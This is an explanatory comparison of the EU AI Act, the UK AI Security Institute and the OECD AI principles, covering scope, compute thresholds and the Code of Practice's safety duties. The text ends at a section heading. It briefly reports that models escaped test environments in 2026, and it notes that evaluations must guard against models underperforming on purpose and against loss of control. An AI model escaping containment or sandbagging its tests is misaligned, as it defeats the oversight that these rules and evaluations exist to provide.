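# The EU AI Act, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD AI Policy Observatory compared

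## What the three institutions are and how they came about

The EU AI Act is a law of the European Union that sets rules for artificial intelligence in its 27 member states. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests the most advanced AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. The OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) is an online platform for data and analysis on AI policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs it to support the AI principles the organisation adopted in 2019.

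All three are official attempts to deal with AI, but one is a law with a regulator, one is a state testing laboratory, and one is an intergovernmental standard with a data platform. They are not rivals, since the United Kingdom belongs to the OECD and the EU has formally accepted the OECD's principles. The observatory's database of national policies includes an entry on the British institute, the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which an OECD analyst filed under "Advisory bodies, offices or processes".

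### Binding law, voluntary commitment and recommendation

The AI Act is a binding law, so it creates duties, and public authorities can act against anyone who breaches them. This was an unusual choice. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

In 2023 the leading AI companies pledged to give a British government taskforce priority access to their systems, though they had no legal duty to make or keep that commitment. When ministers turned the taskforce into a permanent institute (AISI), they could say only, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that they would "seek" the same access for it. AISI still has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance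 Approach Needs a Second Act*. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment between governments and is not legally binding. The countries that accept it, called "Adherents", are expected to do their best to carry it out. The OECD also has a stronger instrument, the Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, but its members did not use it for AI.

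These categories describe instruments, and one institution can use several. Alongside the law, the European Commission promotes an "AI Pact" on its *AI Act* page, under which companies volunteer to meet the main obligations. Binding rules can also take years to apply. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies are not legally required to follow those particular rules until then.

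### The OECD: principles first, then a platform

The OECD began policy work on AI in 2016. In 2018 it set up a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The group's work contributed to the Recommendation, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

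The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone who plays an active part in developing or running AI:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** Those who build and run AI should respect these throughout a system's life, and should provide safeguards such as human oversight, including against misuse.
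- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves.
- **Accountability.** Those responsible should keep a trace of data and decisions, and should manage risk at every phase from design to retirement.

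The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, shape policies that work across borders, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. Throughout the principles, phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" qualify many of the provisions. The principles also contain no numerical threshold and name no authority to check compliance. This looseness made it easier for very different countries to agree, but it also means that two governments can both follow the principles and end up with quite different rules.

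The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it made broader changes, adding the passage on overriding and retiring misbehaving systems, along with passages on misinformation, uses outside a system's intended purpose and environmental sustainability. At that point the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

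OECD.AI dates from February 2020. The Recommendation had instructed an OECD committee to provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy, which led to the observatory and an informal network of outside experts. The observatory's core is a live database of AI strategies and policies that governments can update themselves. It now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

In July 2024 the OECD merged with the Global Partnership on AI, until then a separate group of countries. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi and put the combined membership at 44 countries on six continents. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) describes a plan to seat OECD members and the other partners "on an equal footing" and to cut costs and duplicated work. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the partnership has its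 own ministerial council, plenary and steering group, supported by OECD staff. It kept its old initials, GPAI, which EU officials also use for the unrelated term "general-purpose AI".

### The United Kingdom: from taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and named after large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it the job of accelerating the country's own capability in such models, but within months its focus had shifted to risk. On 7 September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Their statement in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) said the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce's first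 progress report, appeared the same day and argued that such a body was needed because AI companies would be "marking their own homework" without a neutral third party to develop the tests.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. As the summit closed, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the taskforce would become permanent under a new name. The founding paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. The taskforce's other tasks, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capability, stayed with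 the ministry.

The UK body was called the AI Safety Institute for fifteen months, until the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been on security. The founding documents only partly support this, since they included bias, misinformation and effects on democracy among the things to test. The OECD observatory's entry on the institute dates the renaming to January 2025 and describes it as a broadening of the mandate, but the government announced it in February and excluded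 bias from the institute's focus.

In July 2026 a new reorganisation broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) describes as a ministerial department that supports the work of the prime minister. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce", separate from the 2023 taskforce, to drive the government's overall AI strategy. AISI now gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

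### The European Union: a product law that had to take in models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes EU laws. Both the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, must then agree to them. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council's *Timeline*. It modelled the proposal on the EU's product-safety laws, treating an AI system as a product with an intended purpose and setting stricter rules for riskier purposes.

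Classifying AI systems by purpose works well for software that sorts job applications but badly for a model that can draft a contract, write computer code and answer medical questions, because such a model has no single purpose. The member states had begun to see this problem while debating what suppliers owe to the firms that build on their components. The Council's position of 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, already had provisions on "general purpose AI systems". Parliament, which had seen ChatGPT by the time it settled its position in June 2023, went further and placed duties on the developers of the underlying models, whatever anyone later built with them.

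Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The final law regulates "general-purpose AI models" as a separate category, alongside the original rules on AI systems. The common account that ChatGPT forced general-purpose AI into the Act is roughly right about models, but the Council had started work on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The rules on general-purpose models were to apply a year later. The AI Office was to supervise and enforce them (European Commission, 2024). The Office is part of the Commission, and in law any reference to the Office means the Commission. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

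EU legislators have already amended the Act once, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and clarified when the AI Office supervises systems as well as models. Changing those dates took a Commission proposal, negotiations between Parliament and Council, and a formal vote, whereas a British minister renamed AISI in a speech. The institute can change direction faster than legislators can amend the Act, but a future government could also shrink it more easily.

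### The basic terms

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. It does this in pursuit of explicit or implicit goals. Systems differ in how independently they operate and how much they continue to change after release. The important part of the definition is inference, which separates AI from ordinary software that only follows steps a programmer wrote. The Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is nearly the same. AISI's founding paper used a more practical definition, which covers the complete hardware and software through which people develop machine-learning models or make them available to users.

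An **AI model** is harder to define. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected definitions from regulators, standards bodies and academic papers, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model" and related terms. They also found that the OECD had changed its description of a model, from a representation of a system's surroundings in 2022 to a core component that a system uses to draw inferences from inputs in 2024. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, partly clarifies the term. In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Sun and colleagues propose a similar distinction for today's neural networks, in which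 the model is the architecture plus the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the system is the model plus everything around it. For example, ChatGPT was a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5.

The distinction between a model and a system has practical consequences. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues note that this remedy applied to the system, while the data may have remained embedded in the model.

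A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This is a policy term rather than a term of EU law, and AISI's founding paper describes it as contested. The closest term in the Act is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Both descriptions are relative, so an unchanged model can stop qualifying when better ones are released.

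Under the Act, a **provider** develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A **deployer** uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. One firm can be both. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applications is a deployer.

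AISI uses **evaluation** to mean a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, namely what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation is not a pass/fail test, and a bad result does not in itself stop a release.

### What a fair comparison can ask

It is more useful to ask who does each of the jobs involved in governing AI, such as writing rules, testing models, collecting information, acting on breaches and learning from accidents, than to rank the three institutions. A ranking would be misleading because AISI would score lower for imposing no fines, a power it has never had (whether it should get legal powers is now under debate in Britain), and the OECD would score lower for testing no models, which its members never asked it to do.

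Questions about how AI is governed often have answers outside these three institutions. The British government's 2023 approach relied on existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields, so questions about enforcement in Britain are first a matter for bodies such as the competition and medicines regulators, and only then for AISI. The OECD leaves its adherents, which include Britain and the EU, to put its principles into practice. The AI Act places legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, but someone still has to assess what those models can do.

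## Which AI systems and developers each one covers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which depend mostly on what people use a system for, and for general-purpose models, which depend on how capable a model is. A single product can fall under both. If an employer screens job applicants with software built on a large language model, the rules on hiring apply to the software and the rules on models apply to the company that trained the model. AISI, which chooses what to test, and the OECD, whose principles address AI of every kind, draw no such legal boundaries.

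### The Act's rules for AI systems

The European Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. At the top level the Act bans the practice outright. Eight bans have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating people, by subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in the same way
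- social scoring, where a rating of people's behaviour or personality leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits
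- live biometric identification by police in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent attacks and imminent threats to life, or to locate suspects in serious cases

The Digital Omnibus added two more bans, in force since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's consent, which is what "nudification" apps produce. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts nine bans in total because it lists these two together, but the text of the law has ten, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

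The new bans cover only some image generators. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant to produce the banned material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce that material. The European Union also lets testers try to make a system produce abuse material to check its compliance, if national law gives them a defence.

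A system can be **high-risk** in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires a third party to assess, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. Or its use may be listed in the Act, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, judging whether someone can have a loan, identifying people remotely by their biometrics, or border control.

A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Providers judge this for their own systems and don't need an authority's approval. They must document their judgement before release and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

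The Omnibus narrowed the product route. AI that only adds convenience, efficiency or user assistance now counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety. Legislators also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The EU AI Act also sets **transparency duties**, which can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must disclose deep fakes and tell people when a system is used to recognise their emotions or categorise them by biometric data. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed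 it and someone takes editorial responsibility. High-risk systems subject to these duties must still meet the high-risk rules.

The Act imposes almost no specific obligations for all other AI systems, such as spam filters and most video games. The main exception is that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The original text required them to ensure a "sufficient level" of understanding as far as they could, but the Omnibus dropped that standard.

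### Reach beyond the EU, and exemptions

The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and France's Mistral among the developers affected. British developers that sell in the EU must comply, although the Act is not law in Britain. The Act also applies to firms outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. For example, it covers an Indian firm that ranks job applicants for a German employer, even if the firm keeps its software in India.

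Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that supplies a model outside the EU to another company counts as the model's provider in the EU if that company builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU, the company that brought the product to Europe takes on the provider's duties instead. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

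Article 2 of the Act sets out the main exemptions. It exempts AI systems that public or private organisations sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A commercial chatbot is still covered if the company also sells it to an army. The article also exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, and people who use AI in their private lives. Open-source AI systems are exempt unless they fall under the bans, the high-risk rules or the transparency duties.

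Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not trials in real-world conditions. The boundary is less clear for the largest models. The European Commission regards a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, when the model develops general abilities from a huge body of data. It also considers a model that a company uses only internally to be on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU. The scope of the testing exemption began to matter in practice in 2026, when models escaped from test environments.

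### How the Act classifies models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, so a company cannot easily check whether it has built one. The Commission's guidelines therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt.

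The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had proposed a different figure in its consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The threshold is only indicative, so a model below it still counts as general-purpose if it shows real generality. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count, because it does only one job.

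The Act itself sets a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, where it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and so poses **systemic risk**. This is the Act's term for large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that arises from the most capable models and can spread through products built on them. The provider then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

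The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan and reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. A company may therefore have to report a model before it exists. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the company's explanation of how it reached that figure.

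When it notifies the Commission, a provider can try to **rebut the presumption** by arguing, from actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it sees safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the extra duties end then, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

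The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

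Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The European Commission expects only exceptional cases to qualify, according to its *General FAQ*. The new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

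### A worked example

Developers commonly estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from adding roughly two operations per parameter to run one token through the model, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Take two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

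- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Both models are far above 10^23, so both are general-purpose models unless they are unusually narrow. Only the 400-billion-parameter model is above 10^25. With this much data, a model exceeds 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters. The amount of data matters as much as size, so the 70-billion-parameter model would also exceed 10^25 if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

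In this example, the one-third rule means that a company modifying the larger model would become its provider only if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to do so, which is more than the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. For the smaller model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model with a comparatively small set of examples, uses far less compute.

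### Is training compute the right test?

Training compute is a practical measure because it combines the size of a model and the amount of data in one number, and a developer can work it out before training. The Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for capability.

Because high-impact capabilities are relative to the frontier, the fixed threshold of 10^25 becomes a less accurate guide to them as the frontier moves. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a new model can match an older one with much less compute, and a capable model may stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, computing budgets grow, and models that are no longer near the frontier exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably do so within months.

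Another problem is that the threshold excludes **inference-time compute**, the computation a model uses when it answers. Developers have made models much better at hard tasks by letting them reason at length before replying, which uses more of this compute. The compute used to train a model to reason does count, and providers must track the total throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission also advises providers submitting a rebuttal to describe the model's expected use of tools and how much text it can take in at once, but a rebuttal only arises once a model is above the threshold.

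Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The guidelines partly address this. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's own later work on a model as part of the same model. A provider therefore probably cannot avoid its duties by distilling its own model. The guidelines are less effective when a different company trains a small model on answers it obtained as a customer, because that company's own compute may be well below every threshold. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it.

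Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, and the amended Act of July 2026 keeps it at 10^25.

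A higher threshold would free many ordinary models from the extra duties, but it would still miss the efficient or distilled models that the current one misses, and probably more of them. Wrongly including a model is also easier to correct than missing one, because a company that thinks the Act wrongly covers its model has every reason to file a rebuttal, while a company with a powerful model below the threshold has no reason to draw attention to it. The threshold therefore works reasonably well for identifying models the Commission should look at, but less well for measuring how dangerous they are.

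### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules take effect in stages. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists most of the amended dates, and the rest are in the Omnibus and the Commission's guidance.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
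| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses on the Act's list |
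| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12. The European Union said this was because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were behind schedule. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following those standards. Without the standards, each company has to interpret the law's general wording itself, and a regulator may later disagree.

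Other motives played a part. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, reports in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that large technology companies lobbied for more time and simpler rules, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Some civil society organisations saw the Omnibus as a retreat from consumer and human rights they had fought hard for.

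Their objection has some merit. Someone rejected by a CV-sorting system in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules, although other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply. The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exception that continues after the rules begin. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before then can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

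The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* defends the change by saying that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans. This is nearly right, except that the Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus bought the EU time but made changes that were "more cosmetic than real". Raposo and the civil society groups both dislike the outcome but want opposite things. "Cosmetic" is somewhat overstated, since the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery to a separate law and allowed the Commission to limit duties that overlap with other product rules. But it left the core requirements for high-risk systems in place, so a company that found them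 excessive in 2026 will mostly face the same ones in 2027 or 2028.

The value of the delay depends largely on whether the standards arrive in time. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between postponing the rules again and enforcing them while companies still say they cannot interpret them.

### Coverage without legal scope: AISI and the OECD

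AISI chooses which advanced models and serious risks to prioritise, so the 10^25 threshold does not affect its work. It could test the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above because that model is worryingly good at cyber-attacks, and not test the 400-billion-parameter one. It can also examine a model that nobody sells in Britain or the EU, if the developer gives it access or has made the model publicly downloadable.

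This makes AISI's coverage flexible but much narrower than the Act's. Because the institute focuses on security, it doesn't cover most of the Act's high-risk list, including exam scoring and credit decisions, which existing regulators oversee in Britain. But national security is central to AISI's work, while the Act exempts systems that serve only that purpose. AISI can also study models before release if the companies consent, whereas the Act exempts much of a developer's testing at that stage.

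The OECD's principles have the widest coverage of the three, since the same five apply to both spam filters and frontier models in the adherent countries. The OECD also runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire on how organisations manage AI risks, based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed. Any organisation can take part, whatever its size or the compute behind its models, but participation is voluntary, even for developers that the AI Act would oblige to notify the Commission.

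## What the EU requires of developers of the most capable models

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model a basic set of duties, mostly about documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk also have safety duties. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have to meet both sets. The Act states the safety duties in four short clauses, so most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign.

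### Duties of every provider

The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers four main duties:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must keep an up-to-date file on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The file also covers the model's architecture, computing resources and energy consumption.
- **Information for downstream companies.** Firms that build products on the model must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider has to supply this without waiting for a request.
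- **A copyright policy.** EU law lets rights holders opt out of having their work copied for data mining. The provider must have a way to detect these opt-outs and respect them.
- **A training-data summary.** The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before releasing the model.

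Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and don't need a representative. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model free of charge, and must publish its weights (its trained parameters) and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It is reasonable because anyone can examine a published model directly. But they can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, so the copyright policy and the training-data summary are still useful.

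The summary is the only one of the four documents that the Act requires every provider to publish. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the template as a six-page form covering public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, users' data, synthetic data, and how the provider handled opt-outs and removed illegal content. They developed 242 checks of whether a summary is clear, complete and usable by someone who wants to enforce their rights. They then searched for summaries to check and, by 12 January 2026, had found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began.

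That is a poor result for a duty that had applied for five months, but two facts partly explain it. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline may cover some of the updates, since a provider's further work on a model generally counts as part of the same model. It does not cover a wholly new model, even if the provider has older models that qualify.

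### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 55*, in a copy of the law kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

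Article 55 does not name the risks to test for or set a level of risk that is too high. The Code of Practice does more to specify the risks, but largely leaves companies to decide what level is too high. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One chapter offers a standard form for the technical documentation and another covers copyright. The third and longest, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led the work on that chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations elsewhere.

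### From notification to a safety framework

An imaginary company has signed the Code and wants to release a new model on 1 September. It expects training to pass the Act's compute threshold, so it notifies the Commission on 1 March. The company is not applying for permission and can keep training while the Commission reads the notification. It does not have to publish the notification.

The company must then approve a safety and security framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadline at four weeks after the notification or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. Here the deadline is 29 March, four weeks after the notification. The release date affects the deadline only if a company releases a model within six weeks of notifying.

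In the framework, the company sets out the levels of risk it will recognise and the safeguards it would need at each level. It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. It must say whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, and who inside the company is responsible for what. It also chooses "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute, at which it will run quick tests while the model is still in development.

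Management approves the framework, and the company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the framework. After releasing the model, the company must review the framework at least once a year and record what it changed and why.

### Finding and measuring the risks

The company cannot leave out certain risks. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four that every signatory must assess:

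- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for instance if the model makes it much easier for an attacker to obtain or build such a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

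The company must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include threats to privacy and the concentration of power. The company judges whether any of these risks meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, so it has far more discretion over them than over the four named risks.

For each risk, the company then writes scenarios and models how harm could occur. In a cyber scenario, a criminal group with modest skills might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, write code that exploits it and spread the attack. The analysts estimate which of those steps the model makes easier, and by how much. They also collect evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts.

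In the evaluations that follow, testers have to bring out the model's full ability at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for most risks and evaluation methods.

Public benchmarks are not enough for this work. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the risks in the Code and found that heavy testing for bias and false statements could leave whole categories of risk unexamined. It also found no established evaluation frameworks for cyber offence or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Besides benchmarks, the Code lists simulations, attacks by expert testers and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform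 a task with the model's help. But when each company designs its own tests, the AI Office will find it hard to compare the results.

At the end of the analysis, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can express these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It does not have to publish this work at this stage.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. One tier for cyber offence might be that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing, later improvements to the model and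 safeguards that fail.

A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. However, the Code sets no common limit on risk, so two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions while each followed its own framework.

The safeguards consist of safety measures, which reduce harmful behaviour and misuse, and security measures, which prevent theft of the model. Safety measures can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users at first. For security, the company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers roughly as capable as a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for any other attackers it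 expects, which for a leading developer could include states. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Testers from outside the company

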